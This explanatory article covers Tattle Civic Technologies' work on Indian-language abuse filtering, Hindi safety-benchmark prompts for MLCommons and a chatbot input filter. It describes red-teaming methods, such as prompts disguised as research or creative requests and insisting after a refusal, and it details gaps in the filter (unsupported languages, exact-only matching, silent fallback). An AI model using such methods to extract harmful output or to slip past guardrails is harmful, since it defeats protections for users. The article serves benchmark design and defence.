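# Tattle Civic Technologies' AI safety work in Indian languages

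## Tattle's work on online abuse before 2024

Tattle Civic Technologies is an Indian company that builds open-source software and open datasets for dealing with false and abusive content online. Tarunima Prabhakar and Denny George founded it, according to UNICEF's profile *Tattle Civic Technologies*. Work began in 2018, and the company was founded in 2019. It first worked on misinformation on WhatsApp and similar chat apps. Tattle's *Annual Report* for 2019–20 lists datasets of fact-checked images and videos, a service for checking whether an image has already been fact-checked, and one source of income, a USD 100,000 AI Ethics grant. By early 2022 the team had concluded that hate speech and misinformation were hard to separate, which Tattle's *Annual Report* for 2021–22 gives as the reason it began working on tools against hateful content.

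The company has relied on small grants and, increasingly, on paid work. In 2021–22 its funds included USD 7,574 of personal capital. The next year consulting brought in USD 32,000, the same amount as a grant for a media literacy game, according to Tattle's *Annual Report* for 2022–23. In the year to February 2025 technical consulting earned about USD 133,000, or 93% of the revenue in Tattle's *Annual Report* for that year, compared with one grant of USD 10,000. The newest backer is the UNICEF Venture Fund, which invests in open-source start-ups. Femtech Insider lists a Tattle project in the fund's first group of "femtech" companies (technology for women's health and safety), a group that joined the fund in 2026, according to UNICEF (2026).

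Since 2024 Tattle has also worked on the safety of large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers train an LLM on large amounts of text, and it writes a response to whatever text it receives.

A prompt is the text that a user gives the model. Most prompts are harmless, but safety testers deliberately write harmful ones, such as a request for help threatening a former partner, to see whether the model complies.

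A safety benchmark is a fixed set of such prompts with a method for judging the responses. Testers give every model the same prompts so that they can compare models.

A guardrail is a check that developers add to a model's inputs or outputs. It might check a user's message for abusive words before the model receives it, or block a response that contains someone's phone number.

Benchmarks and guardrails both require someone to decide which words and requests are harmful. Tattle had been working on that problem since 2021 in a project named Uli, though for a different purpose.

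### Uli, the browser plugin

Uli is a browser plugin that blurs abusive words on the page a person is reading. The name is the Tamil word for chisel, and Tattle explains in *What is Uli* (2026) that the plugin is meant to put the chisel in the hands of the people who receive the abuse. Tattle began building it in 2021 in response to online gender-based violence, meaning the harassment and abuse of women and LGBTQIA+ people on the internet. It worked with the Centre for Internet and Society, an Indian research organisation, on a grant from the Digital Society Challenge. Tattle's timeline dates the public launch to July 2022. The first version covered Hindi, Tamil and Indian English, and Tattle added Malayalam in late 2023.

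Between July and October 2021, the team consulted more than thirty people, in interviews and in groups, whose activism or research dealt with gender and minority rights in South Asia. *The Uli Dataset* (Arora, Jinadoss and colleagues, 2023) reports two of their views that shaped the project. Participants weren't worried about a filter hiding too much, at least for classes of speech such as hate speech. (A filter in the user's own browser doesn't delete anyone's posts.) They also wanted it to catch posts that stay up because they don't break platform rules. Uli therefore started from a broader idea of abuse than a platform's moderators would use.

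Uli's basic feature is word matching that runs entirely in the user's browser. According to Tattle's *Privacy Preserving Features of Uli* (2022), the plugin looks first for exact matches with a list of slurs, then for near matches based on Levenshtein distance (the number of single-letter insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one word into another). Near matches matter because people misspell slurs. They also use English words that sound like a Hindi or Tamil slur, which Tattle's *Why We Built Uli's Redaction of Slurs Feature* describes as especially common in mixed-language communities. This method catches many misspellings, but not ordinary words that a group has agreed to use as insults.

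Tattle added a second feature to Uli. If users agreed, it sent the tweets on their screen to Tattle's server, where a machine-learning classifier checked whether each tweet as a whole was gendered abuse. Uli also let people archive abusive posts and ask contacts for help in responding.

Most users were not asking for the classifier. In *…the tool is under development…*, an essay about her time on the team, Cheshta Arora (2023) recalls an activist who wanted to keep the filtering simple and put the effort into archiving and making complaints easier. A team member answered that machine learning was a priority because the languages had so few resources and the team had promised it to the funders. At demonstrations after the launch, most users were still asking for other things. In July 2023, the team wrote in Tattle's *Making of Uli* (2023) that the tool's features did not fit how people used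 social media, which was mostly through phone apps rather than browsers. Citing limited staff and computing resources, the team switched off the redaction of whole tweets for the time being, and it extended the blurring of single words to all websites. The word list and the classifier's training data proved to be the more durable products.

### The slur list

When the project started, the team could not find a usable list of slurs in Hindi, Tamil or Indian English. It first tried to collect one in a three-hour online workshop with activists, academics and community workers. Cheshta Arora describes long silences and a session that ended half an hour early. Participants doubted that any list could be complete. They also immediately saw the main technical difficulty, which was that word-matching software cannot distinguish an insult from the same word used between friends or reclaimed by the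 people it targets.

The team switched to smaller groups and individual conversations, which worked better. Over thirty activists and researchers contributed to the first archive of abusive words in Tamil, Hindi and English, according to Mozilla Foundation's *A Community Based Tool to Block Hateful Content on Social Media*.

From 2023 Tattle tried to address the workshop's objection by recording more about each word. It partnered with four feminist organisations. Two of them, the media outlets Khabar Lahariya and Feminism in India, tested whether Uli could help with the abuse that their journalism attracts. The other two, Point of View and the queer feminist group Nazariya, helped to turn the list into a lexicon, which was meant to note, for example, whether a community has appropriated a word or whether friends use it casually. A second round of collection in late 2023 added over 50 Malayalam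 words and more than 300 annotations. Akash SS of the Citizen Digital Foundation did most of the Malayalam work, as the team noted that December in Tattle's *Making of Uli* (2023).

Tattle released the enlarged list in April 2024, with more than 600 entries across Hindi, Tamil, Malayalam and Indian English. According to Mozilla Foundation's *Expanded Indian Language Data Set Mitigates Hate Speech Online in India, Elsewhere* (2024), each entry's metadata records the slur's meaning, usage and severity, which researchers, activists and the partner organisations worked out together in online sessions. The list has probably grown since, because Tattle later let people submit words through the plugin.

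The metadata helps a person more than it helps a filter. A moderator who does not know a Tamil insult can look up what it means and how bad it is, but a note that some people use a word affectionately does not settle whether a particular sentence is affectionate. Tattle's *Context Matters* (2024) explains that Tattle leaves part of that judgement to users, who can add words to a private list or write in to argue for removing a word from the public one. In *Meta Hidden Words and Uli*, which offers the list for pasting into Instagram's word filter, Tattle acknowledges another weakness by asking how a static list can keep up with a changing language.

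In 2023, after social media companies had cut their trust and safety teams, Tattle argued that those companies should have built such slur lists themselves, as they had for English, and should pay to use Tattle's. Mozilla's Data Futures Lab took Tattle into its programme to work out who should have access to the data and how contributors should share any revenue. The 2024 release was nevertheless open, and the slur list later became the basis of a filter for non-profits' chatbots.

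### The Uli dataset

Tattle created the Uli dataset to address posts that are abusive without containing a slur, which a list of words cannot capture. The dataset consists of public Twitter posts in Hindi, Tamil and Indian English, each judged by at least one person who knows gendered abuse from experience or activism. The paper about it won an Outstanding Paper award at the Workshop on Online Abuse and Harms in 2024.

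Arora and colleagues first collected about 1.3 million posts from 2018 to 2021. They searched for posts containing words from the slur list, posts by accounts known for abuse, and replies to influential women. They replaced every user handle so that annotators could not see who was writing to whom.

Most of these posts were still harmless, and a random sample would have contained little abuse. The team therefore ran the collection through several existing hate-speech and misogyny classifiers and averaged their scores. For English and Hindi, it divided the posts into ten bands by score. It drew 400 posts each from the top and bottom bands, 1,000 each from the four middle bands, where the classifiers disagreed or were unsure, and 800 each from the rest. Tamil had too few posts for ten bands, so the team took 4,000 from the lower half of the scale and 4,000 from the upper half. Because of this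 sampling, the share of abuse in the dataset does not indicate the share on Twitter.

The questions took longer to settle. Four researchers on the team spent three months labelling small batches, at first with fine distinctions between threats, sarcasm, body shaming, transphobia and so on. They cut these down because the annotators would be activists with other jobs. Then, in trial rounds, pairs of annotators labelled a hundred posts at a time and discussed their differences. It emerged that each person was imagining a context for the post, above all who its target was. The team split its main question in two to deal with this, and the final version asked:

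1. Is the post gendered abuse when its target is *not* a person of marginalised gender or sexuality?
2. Is it gendered abuse when its target *is* such a person?
3. Is it explicit or aggressive, even in jest?

The first question picks out open misogyny, such as a claim that women are unfit for public life. The second is wider, since the annotators held that any hate speech becomes gendered abuse when somebody aims it at a woman or a queer person. (The paper's final list of tasks attaches these two explanations the other way round, but the answers fit the wider reading of the second question. Adding up the paper's counts, annotators answered "no" to the first and "yes" to the second 5,956 times, and the reverse 1,035 times.)

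Twenty annotators started and sixteen finished, six for Hindi and five each for Tamil and English. They were women or LGBTQIA+ people, most of them active in gender and sexuality research or activism in India, and at least a third identified as Muslim or Dalit (Dalits are the castes that Hindu society long treated as untouchable). They worked from March to July 2022 and were paid per post. They annotated 7,638 posts in English, 7,714 in Hindi and 7,914 in Tamil.

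The table gives the agreement between annotators and the performance of two classifiers that the team trained on their answers. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 when annotators agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. Macro F1 is the average of two scores, one for "yes" and one for "no". Each score combines how often the classifier is right when it gives that answer with the share of true cases it finds. A perfect macro F1 is 1.

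| Language | Question | Agreement (alpha) | IndicBERT (F1) | XLM-T (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1. Abuse, other target | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.77 |
| English | 2. Abuse, marginalised target | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.70 |
| English | 3. Explicit or aggressive | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.74 |
| Hindi | 1. Abuse, other target | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.74 |
| Hindi | 2. Abuse, marginalised target | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Hindi | 3. Explicit or aggressive | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
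| Tamil | 1. Abuse, other target | 0.49 | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| Tamil | 2. Abuse, marginalised target | 0.41 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Tamil | 3. Explicit or aggressive | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.90 |

The agreement is low. As a common rule of thumb, content analysts look for an alpha of about 0.67 before drawing even tentative conclusions, and only the Tamil answers on explicit language reach it. Annotators in every language agreed least on the second question, the one closest to Uli's purpose. Arora and colleagues expected disagreement on a subjective matter, and they published each annotator's answers separately so that later users would not have to reduce them to a majority vote. They could not explain why agreement was higher in Tamil. The posts, the reading of the guideline, or the mix of annotators may have differed.

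The classifier results look better, at least for XLM-T, a model already trained on tweets. IndicBERT, which had been trained on Indian languages, did tolerably on Tamil but failed on English. Its English scores are no better than a program could get by giving every post the same answer, which can score up to 0.5.

Even the XLM-T figures need some care. About four-fifths of the posts have only one annotator, and the team trained the classifier on those. It tested on the rest, taking the majority answer as correct. The training labels were therefore single opinions on questions where a second person would often have answered differently, and the test scores don't reflect disagreement among the annotators. An F1 of 0.70 on the second English question shows that a model can predict the majority answer of a small panel fairly well, but it is weaker evidence that the model can recognise abuse.

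### Who decides what counts as abuse

As with Uli, Tattle's AI work lets people who experience abuse, or who help others respond to it, decide what counts as abuse. They supply the words, help define the categories and label the examples. Tattle calls this an expert-led participatory method, where "expert" refers to that experience, not to an academic post. Tattle describes its 2024 project for MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, as a test of the method it had piloted with Uli. The project produced 2,000 Hindi prompts.

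The main argument for the method is that expert annotators recognise abuse that outsiders would miss. Dharini Priscilla, one of the Tamil annotators, points out in Tattle's account that Tamil slurs change from one city to the next, and that a reader needs to know the local politics, religion and popular culture to understand them. Arora and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment by Zeerak Waseem, in which classifiers trained on feminist activists' labels outperformed those trained on amateurs' labels. They did not repeat that comparison by having ordinary Hindi or Tamil speakers label the same posts, so the Uli paper cannot show how far the experts' judgements differ from other people's, or whether the difference improves a filter.

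The drawbacks are easier to document. There are few such annotators, and the work is slow and unpleasant. One annotator congratulated the team on having built a "perfect torture machine". Cheshta Arora writes that annotators were expected to label 40 posts an hour and had to imagine each post in several contexts. The original plan was to label 8,000 posts per language, with a fifth of them each going to three people. At the expected pace, that would have taken 280 hours per language, or roughly fifty hours per person.

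The sixteen activists also do not represent all speakers of the three languages. They varied in religion and caste, but most came from large cities such as Delhi, Bangalore, Pune and Chennai, and they shared a commitment to gender rights that many Hindi or Tamil speakers do not have. Participants in the failed workshop had objected to the material because, they said, only an urban, English-speaking elite used Twitter and images did more harm than text. Arora and colleagues accept the point about images. They also doubt that the approach would work for many more languages, because the core team had to include speakers of every language it covered, which was possible with three languages but might not have been with ten.

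## The Hindi safety prompts written for MLCommons in 2024

Tattle wrote its Hindi prompts in the autumn of 2024 for MLCommons, a consortium that grew out of a community for benchmarking the speed of machine-learning systems. MLCommons was building AILuminate, a safety benchmark for general-purpose chatbots. Its working group had identified 13 categories of harm, and the trial version published in April 2024 covered seven of them, according to AIwire's *MLCommons Announces AI Safety v0.5 Proof of Concept* (2024). The first full version followed in December. It sorted prompts by kind of harm into 12 hazard categories, including violent crimes, hate, privacy, defamation, and suicide and self-harm.

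According to *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025), the test software sends the chatbot 12,000 prompts, 1,000 for each category, without follow-up questions. A group of language models then judges whether each response breaks MLCommons' written rules. MLCommons keeps these official prompts secret so that developers can't tune their models to them, and it has a second set of 12,000 for practice. The grade depends on how many responses break the rules compared with a reference system. A chatbot with more than three times as many rule-breaking responses as the reference system is graded "Poor", and one with less than half as many is graded "Very Good".

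The first version was in English only. MLCommons planned French, Chinese and Hindi versions. It let its three main prompt suppliers produce them with a mix of machine translation and human revision, though it knew this had drawbacks. According to MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard*, Tattle's project addressed the problems of the suppliers' use of machine translation and their "lay understanding" of Hindi-speaking India.

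MLCommons invited proposals for pilot projects in June and July 2024 and chose Tattle from more than 20 applicants. Tattle had two months to write 2,000 Hindi prompts in two hazard categories. Its final report, *AI Safety Benchmark Datasets in Hindi* (2024), is the main source on the project.

### The workshops

Tattle recruited 24 experts, all native or fluent Hindi speakers. It looked for people who belonged to, worked with or campaigned for communities that often face hate and violence. It also wanted people who had worked with perpetrators or studied "dark creativity", the use of creative ideas to predict malevolent actions. The group included fact-checkers, social workers, counselling psychologists, a BBC Hindi producer, the founder of a news site on Dalit issues, and staff of a foundation that runs a helpline for victims of online violence. Most had worked with Tattle before.

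Tattle picked hate as the first category because of its experience with Uli, and let the experts choose the second. At the end of the first workshop, the experts could vote for violent crimes, non-violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, or suicide and self-harm. Most of those who voted chose sex-related crimes.

Six online workshops took place between 18 September and 15 October 2024, each lasting 60 to 90 minutes. The three on hate were a week apart, and the three on sex-related crimes were held within twelve days. The experts spoke Hindi and worked in groups of six to eight, each with a facilitator. They typed their prompts into a shared document in Hindi, in Hindi written with Latin letters, or in English. Some who had joined by phone sent theirs over WhatsApp.

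The first session opened with forty minutes on ground rules, language models and safety benchmarks. The facilitators then asked for prompts that were hateful or might produce a hateful response. In the second workshop, they asked for prompts that looked innocent but could draw out hateful content, for example by posing as a request for help with research or creative writing. The experts came up with more than 150 of these.

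The experts found it harder to write disguised prompts about sex-related crimes, such as gang rape and trafficking, and so wrote fewer of them. Tattle attributes this partly to existing filters, which already catch plain words for these crimes, and partly to the team's experience, since it had spent years turning hate into tasks for volunteers but had not done the same for sex-related crimes. In the first session the experts also kept to a narrow range of topics. For the second, the facilitators asked them to think about who the offender and the target were, how they knew each other and where the crime took place, and handed out news coverage of real incidents. Some of the most specific knowledge, about local forms of caste-based sexual violence, came up only after long discussion. In the last workshop one group wrote prompts individually while the other only talked, and the team looked for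 ideas in that discussion.

Tattle paid the experts a fixed fee for each workshop and asked them to attend at least three. It also set aside money for psychological support, which it offered through The Alternative Story, an Indian mental health organisation whose members were among the experts. Participants told Tattle that the work had been hard on them, especially the closely spaced workshops on sex-related crimes, and some used the support.

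After each workshop, a translator put all the prompts into Hindi in Devanagari, the usual script for Hindi. The team used Google Translate for some of this work, and a person checked the results. A team member then checked that each prompt fitted its category and labelled it with the identity it targeted or the crime it described. Each hate prompt also received a persona, the type of user it imitates: an ordinary user, an unskilled malicious user or a skilled malicious user.

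### What the prompts contain

The finished set has 2,014 prompts.

| How the prompt came about | Hate | Sex-related crimes |
|---|---|---|
| An expert wrote it | 359 | 493 |
| The team built it from a stereotype an expert described | 223 | – |
| The team wrote it | – | 96 |
| The team filled in a template | 419 | 274 |
| The team filled in a template made with a language model | – | 83 |
| A language model wrote it | – | 17 |
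| The team varied the punctuation or symbols of a prompt | – | 50 |
| **Total** | **1,001** | **1,013** |

Experts thus wrote 852 prompts in full, about 42% of the set. They wrote 49% of the prompts on sex-related crimes but only 36% of those on hate, even though they found hate prompts easier to write. Their influence on the hate prompts was greater than these figures suggest, because the stereotypes and templates also came from the workshops.

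A template is a sentence with a blank in it. For hate prompts, the team filled the blanks with slurs and derogatory phrases from its own slur list and from two research datasets of stereotypes. Templates make it easier to reach a target of 1,000 prompts, but the prompts resemble one another, and a model that handles one well will probably handle the others well too. Ghosh and colleagues list adding prompts this way among the ways a benchmark can mislead, and suggest that prompt writers report how many templates they used. Tattle doesn't report this number. Templates and symbol changes account for 826 prompts, nearly as many as the experts wrote.

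Tattle used Llama 3.1, a language model Meta had released for anyone to run, mainly for the skilled persona. The model wrote different ways of claiming to be an Indian academic or professional and of insisting after a refusal, which the team combined with different crimes. The team prompted the model in English and had a person translate the results. Tattle found the model good at inventing characters, but had to rework the text heavily before it sounded like something people in India would say.

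Religion is the most common target in the hate prompts (228), followed by women (178), LGBTQIA+ people (135), caste (131), regional identity (84) and Adivasis, India's tribal peoples (64). Only 14 concern men. Many of the prompts involve ordinary relationships, such as landlord and tenant or employer and employee, and Indian disputes over food, citizenship or reserved places in public institutions. One expert brought up a false rumour that B. R. Ambedkar, the Dalit jurist who led the drafting of India's constitution, committed a sexual assault. Recognising a prompt about the rumour as an attack on Dalits requires knowing who Ambedkar is and what he means to them.

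In the other category, 332 prompts describe sexual harassment, including stalking, and 308 describe assault. Another 103 cover indecent exposure, voyeurism, pornography and intimate images shared or faked without consent. Sexual exploitation and blackmail account for 81, prostitution for 51, trafficking for 21, abortion and the killing of female foetuses for 13, and acid attacks for 9.

### Where the definitions did not fit India

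The trial version of AILuminate defined sex-related crimes as sexual assault, sexual harassment, trafficking, prostitution and indecent exposure. To apply that in India, Tattle first had to decide whether "crime" meant a crime under Indian law. Marital rape is not an offence there, and the law defines rape as something a man does to a woman, so a strictly legal reading would have left out marital rape and the rape of men. Tattle therefore told the experts to include any act they believed was or should be a crime in India. The experts wanted to set the law aside and start from violence and power, and recommended the United Nations convention on discrimination against women (CEDAW) as a foundation.

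MLCommons counted a response as safe if it only gave facts about a crime. The experts also objected to this, because some facts are illegal to seek in India, where the law forbids identifying the victim of a sex-related crime or the sex of a foetus. Large numbers of Indians have searched online for victims' names after notorious rape cases. Tattle included requests for such facts among its prompts, but a model probably would not lose marks for answering them under the rules in Ghosh and colleagues' paper, which still allow information about sex-related crimes. The benchmark's privacy category might not help either, because it allows publicly available information about a person, and a victim's name may already be widely shared on social media.

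Some of the hate prompts have a similar problem. Tattle took its definition of hate speech from the United Nations and included political affiliation among the identities people attack. MLCommons' full version explicitly permits a model to demean people for their political affiliation. Thirty-five of Tattle's prompts target political identity, so a model could respond to them with abuse and still pass. The full version also dropped prostitution and indecent exposure from its list of sex-related crimes, although the list gives only examples.

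MLCommons used the same rules for every country so that grades would be comparable. Ghosh and colleagues describe the first version as a common denominator that treats all places alike, with regional requirements left for later. If the rules for Hindi differed from those for English, nobody could tell whether a lower Hindi grade meant a less safe model or a stricter rule. But uniform rules also prevent some of what Tattle's experts knew about India from affecting a model's score, however good the prompts are.

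The experts also had trouble with the categories and personas. Their prompts often combined hate and sexual violence, as happens in life when somebody threatens a woman with rape because of her caste or religion. Tattle asked MLCommons to let a prompt belong to more than one category. Limiting each prompt to one category could distort the separate grades for hate and for sex-related crimes. It matters less for the overall grade, because MLCommons' judges mark a response as a violation if it breaks the rules of any category. The experts also found it more natural to write as a victim or a perpetrator than as a malicious user with a given level of skill, and the line between simple and advanced malice wasn't always clear to them. The full version of the benchmark has only two personas, one direct and one with some knowledge of how to mislead a model, and either can be "malicious or vulnerable".

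Some of the experts pointed out that when a user asks a model about self-harm or domestic violence, it may recommend services in other countries. Tattle notes that such a response is not strictly unsafe but does nothing to protect a user in India. AILuminate can't detect this problem because its judges check only for violations, and a refusal that lists an American phone number contains none. Tattle did not name the models or count how often this happened, so the remark is evidence of a gap in the benchmark but gives little indication of how common the failure was.

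### The other vendor's prompts

MLCommons gave Tattle a sample of Hindi prompts from another supplier. Tattle concluded that the hate prompts were translated from American English. Several described prejudice against Black or Jewish people, who are not the main targets of hate in India, and the Hindi was excessively formal. The prompts on sex-related crimes were better because they described acts that also happen in India, but their language was formal too, and they missed many Indian practices, settings and relationships.

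This is a plausible account, given that MLCommons allowed its suppliers to use machine translation, but Tattle was judging a competitor's work. It does not report how many prompts it sampled or how many had these faults, and it didn't have anyone rate the two sets blind. In MLCommons' own check, fifteen volunteers each looked at 30 to 50 prompts to see whether they were realistic, and found the suppliers' work generally satisfactory. But they saw at most 750 prompts across four languages, and realism is a looser standard than the one Tattle had in mind, because a translated prompt about prejudice against Black Americans may be realistic without testing how a model handles caste.

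A better test would give both sets of prompts to the same models and count the unsafe responses. MLCommons promised an analysis of the two sets, and Ghosh and colleagues write that a separate report contains it. They cite Vaidya, Prabhakar and colleagues (2025), but *Analysis of Indic Language Capabilities in LLMs* surveys how well models handle Indian languages and expressly leaves out safety datasets. The comparison does not seem to have appeared. Without it, there is no evidence that Tattle's prompts expose more failures than the other supplier's, though there is good reason to think they are more Indian.

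Tattle acknowledges that, for lack of time and money, the experts did not review one another's prompts, and its staff checked only whether each prompt fitted its category. It writes that in a more thorough project, an odd number of experts would have reviewed every prompt, which would have given a better idea of whether it was factual, relevant and harmful. The low agreement among the Uli annotators suggests that such reviews would have found many disagreements.

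It is also uncertain whether people type such prompts into chatbots. Tattle relies on the experts' experience to judge this. Two of them said they had based prompts on questions they heard in gender training sessions or while working with survivors and perpetrators. That makes the content credible, but people may ask a trainer different questions from the ones they type in private.

The group also leaned heavily towards gender and minority issues, which Tattle calls its "feminist standpoint" and attributes to both its own past work and the people it invited. This is partly a strength in a set of hate prompts, since minorities are the usual targets. But the counts depend on who was in the workshops, and another group of Hindi speakers might have written more about regional or political hatred. Some participants thought the group was still too narrow and wanted more trans and queer members.

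Most of Tattle's recommendations follow from these difficulties. It advised MLCommons to tie its definitions to international frameworks such as CEDAW, or to develop them with teams in different regions, so that each team doesn't have to improvise. It recommended loose guidance in workshops, because overly strict definitions can make participants less inventive. It also wanted the exercise repeated in more languages before drawing conclusions about how well the framework applies elsewhere. The experts wanted credit for their work, regular collection of new prompts, and attention to AI-generated images. These images are popular in India, where people rely heavily on pictures, video and sound online.

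### What happened to the prompts

MLCommons' own pages conflict on whether Tattle's prompts were put into use. *Robust Assessment Standard* says they were "included in the v1.0 Hindi benchmark", but MLCommons repeatedly postponed releasing a Hindi benchmark. At the launch in December 2024, insideHPC's *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark* (2024) said that French, Chinese and Hindi versions were due in early 2025. MLCommons released the French version in February 2025 and moved Hindi to later that year. In May, MLCommons (2025) announced a partnership with NASSCOM, the Indian technology trade association, "to develop India-specific, Hindi-language benchmarks", which suggests that much of the work remained. In June 2026 MLCommons still described Hindi as "in development" and offered results in English and French only.

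MLCommons most likely added Tattle's prompts to a Hindi set that it had not released. It had published no Hindi scores for any model by June 2026, so the public had not yet learned anything from the prompts about how safely chatbots behave in Hindi. Tattle's *Building a Safety Benchmark Dataset in Hindi* marks the project as concluded and mentions no later use of the prompts. A Hindi benchmark also needs models that can reliably judge Hindi responses. Ghosh and colleagues name a lack of reliable judge models as an obstacle for many African languages, but they don't say whether it delayed the Hindi benchmark.

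Meanwhile, MLCommons took up Hindi again in a separate benchmark that combines text with images. MLCommons' *The Performance and Representation Gap* (2026) set the benchmark's first release for summer 2026 and named a centre at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras as the Indian partner. The design is much closer to what Tattle's experts had asked for, because partners in each region decide which responses are appropriate and the prompts can cover risks arising from local laws. MLCommons does not mention Tattle in connection with this work, so it is unclear whether the pilot influenced it.

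The new project still relies on translation, but regional partners now develop the prompts, and each English prompt has a translation into at least one local language, such as Hindi or Tamil. This should prevent the mismatch Tattle saw in the hate prompts, where the targets were American. MLCommons' *Expanding AILuminate* says native speakers check the prompts, but the translations may still have the stiff, formal Hindi that Tattle also complained of.

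## Safety filters for non-profits' chatbots, 2025 to 2026

Tattle wrote the MLCommons prompts to test general-purpose models. In 2025 it began advising Indian non-profits that were building their own chatbots on top of such models, and it built a filter for them. The work came through Project Tech4Dev, a group of software firms and funders that makes open-source technology for non-profits. The entrepreneur Donald Lobo started the group, and his family foundation supports it, according to IDR's *Project Tech4Dev*.

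Tech4Dev and The Agency Fund, a philanthropic fund, ran a programme from September to December 2025 in which seven non-profits each developed an AI service with the help of one or two mentors. One of the mentors, Manohar Sreekanth, writes in *Collaboration and Caution* that two outside organisations advised all seven non-profits, Digital Futures Lab on responsible AI and Tattle on safety.

Staff from three of the non-profits talked about their services at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, and Digital Watch's *How nonprofits are using AI-based innovations to scale their impact* (2026) has an automatic transcript. Most of the problems they described were mundane. Simple Education Foundation had built a WhatsApp chatbot that gives teachers classroom advice. The foundation expected teachers to start by typing "hi", but they typed their problem straight away, and the chatbot never asked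 the questions it needed to give specific advice. Some teachers also asked off-topic questions, which the chatbot answered. Avanti Fellows used a language model to turn pupils' test results into scripts for mentoring conversations. The model sometimes made things up, so the teachers did not fully trust the scripts.

### Defining a bad answer

At the first workshop, Tattle gave the non-profits a set of prompts and asked them to write an acceptable and an unsafe response to each. Tarunima Prabhakar (2025), in *Reflections on Building Safety Guardrails for Tech4Dev*, recalls that the non-profits found the acceptable responses easy. They treated anything in their knowledge base, the collection of documents that a chatbot searches before it replies, as acceptable and everything else as unsafe.

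That rule would work for software that can only return stored answers, but a language model writes a new response each time, and some of its responses will contain things that are not in the documents. Prabhakar writes that such systems can be over 95% accurate in controlled conditions but may make things up more than 20% of the time in other conditions. The second figure comes from a company's online glossary, so it is only a rough indication. Under the non-profits' rule, a pointless remark about the weather and encouragement to self-harm would both be "unsafe", and nobody could tell from the label which to fix first.

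The non-profits were as worried about useless answers as about harmful ones. Tattle had started with the usual lists of AI risks, but Prabhakar admits that product teams don't think in those terms. The non-profits' priorities make sense, because harmful answers do more damage, but useless ones are more common and make a service less worth using. An answer can also be bad because it sounds too confident, or because a woman gets different advice from a man.

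Researchers have published many frameworks and benchmarks for these failures, but Prabhakar thinks they give little help to people who build applications. Most are written for the companies that train the underlying models. A non-profit that finds bias in its chatbot's answers usually can't retrain the model, because it is renting someone else's. The frameworks' categories also overlap, as Tattle's experts had found when writing the Hindi prompts. A non-profit can change the chatbot's instructions, its documents and the messages that go in and out, so it needs a way of sorting failures that shows which of these to change.

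Tattle planned to work this out from the non-profits' past conversations and some small-scale red teaming, in which people deliberately probe a system for failures. It would sort the inputs to learn which messages to block, divert or send to the model, and sort the outputs by how far they fell short and what could happen as a result. Abusive messages need the same treatment in every service, but bad advice about careers has different consequences from bad advice about pregnancy. The method is slow because only the non-profits know their users well enough to judge those consequences.

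Prabhakar suspected that a repeatable procedure for checking safety would help non-profits more than ready-made filters would. Nobody had even rough figures for how likely each failure was or how much harm it did. She also thought product teams were right to resist checks that slow replies or add costs. This work was at the planning stage in late 2025, and her post reports no results.

### The Tattle Safety API

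Meanwhile, Tattle had built a filter for the inputs. The Tattle Safety API is a small service to which a chat platform sends each user's message before the chatbot's model receives it. The API returns a verdict, and the platform acts on it. Two documents describe how it works, the technical documentation in Tattle's *Content Moderation API* and the workshop slides in Tattle's *AI Safety Guardrails*. A message goes through up to three checks:

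1. **The slur list.** The API looks for words from Tattle's list, which had 630 entries at the time of the workshop. If it finds one, the platform asks the user to enter a different question.
2. **Llama Guard.** This is a language model that Meta trained to label text as safe or unsafe. If it labels the message unsafe, the user again sees a request for a different question.
3. **The custom list.** Each non-profit can supply words and phrases that matter in its own work or region. If one appears, the platform sends the message to the non-profit's staff for review.

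If a message passes all three, it goes to the chatbot's model, which in Tattle's diagram is one of OpenAI's.

Suppose a teacher asks a chatbot how to explain fractions to ten-year-olds. The API finds no slur, Llama Guard labels the question safe, and nothing on the custom list matches. The API returns "safe" as its reason, the platform passes the question on, and the teacher gets an answer. If someone sends the same chatbot an insult containing a common Hindi slur, the API finds the word at the first check. It returns a verdict to block the message, along with the matching word and the slur list as the reason. Llama Guard doesn't run, the chatbot's model never receives the insult, and the sender has to try again.

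When a message matches the custom list in the third check, the API gives that list as the reason, which is meant to trigger a review by staff. But the field for blocking the message is set to "false", as it is for harmless messages. A platform that reads only this field would send the message to the model without alerting anyone.

### What the filter misses

Because word matching ignores context, it could do harm at a non-profit that works on violence or harassment. If a woman asking for help repeated a slur that a man had called her, she would be told to enter a different question. Misspelt slurs may also get past the list, because the slides describe the matching as exact and the API's documentation doesn't mention a search for near matches like Uli's.

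Llama Guard is supposed to catch what the slur list misses, and it may often do so in English and Hindi. The slides link to Llama Guard 3, which supports eight languages according to Meta's *Llama Guard 3 8B*. Hindi is the only Indian language among them. Tattle's slur list also covers Tamil and Malayalam, but Llama Guard 3 does not support either, so a threat in Tamil that contains no listed slur could reach the chatbot's model without any reliable check. Bengali, Marathi and Telugu have neither a slur list nor Llama Guard support.

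Tattle's documentation gives no error rates for the API as a whole. Meta publishes some for Llama Guard 3, from internal tests. In Hindi, its F1 score was 0.871 and it wrongly flagged 5.0% of safe text. In English, on a slightly different test, the figures were 0.939 and 4.0%. GPT-4 did much worse in Hindi, wrongly flagging 20.6%, but Meta had trained Llama Guard on the test's definitions of harm, while GPT-4 was only given them in its instructions.

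Wrongly flagging 5% of safe messages matters more in a chatbot than in a test, because most people who write to a non-profit are not abusive. In Meta's multilingual test of users' messages, Llama Guard 3 caught 90% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 5.4% of the safe ones. If a chatbot received 1,000 messages and ten were unsafe, a filter with those rates would catch nine of the ten and block about 53 harmless messages. The number of harmless messages blocked might be lower in practice, since everyday questions may be easier to classify than test material. A non-profit that already worries about useless answers could measure this before turning the filter on by running old conversations through the API.

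When Llama Guard is unavailable, the API skips that check and relies on the word lists. None of the documented response fields indicates this, so a message checked only against the word lists can still be marked "safe".

Tattle's diagram also shows no check on the chatbot's replies. Developers could send the replies through the same API, since it accepts any text and Meta trained Llama Guard to classify responses as well, but it would not catch a made-up trend in a pupil's marks, which is neither abusive nor dangerous. The API deals with abusive messages from users, the one problem on which Prabhakar expected every non-profit to agree, but not with most of what had worried the non-profits at the first workshop.

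### Different rules for different services

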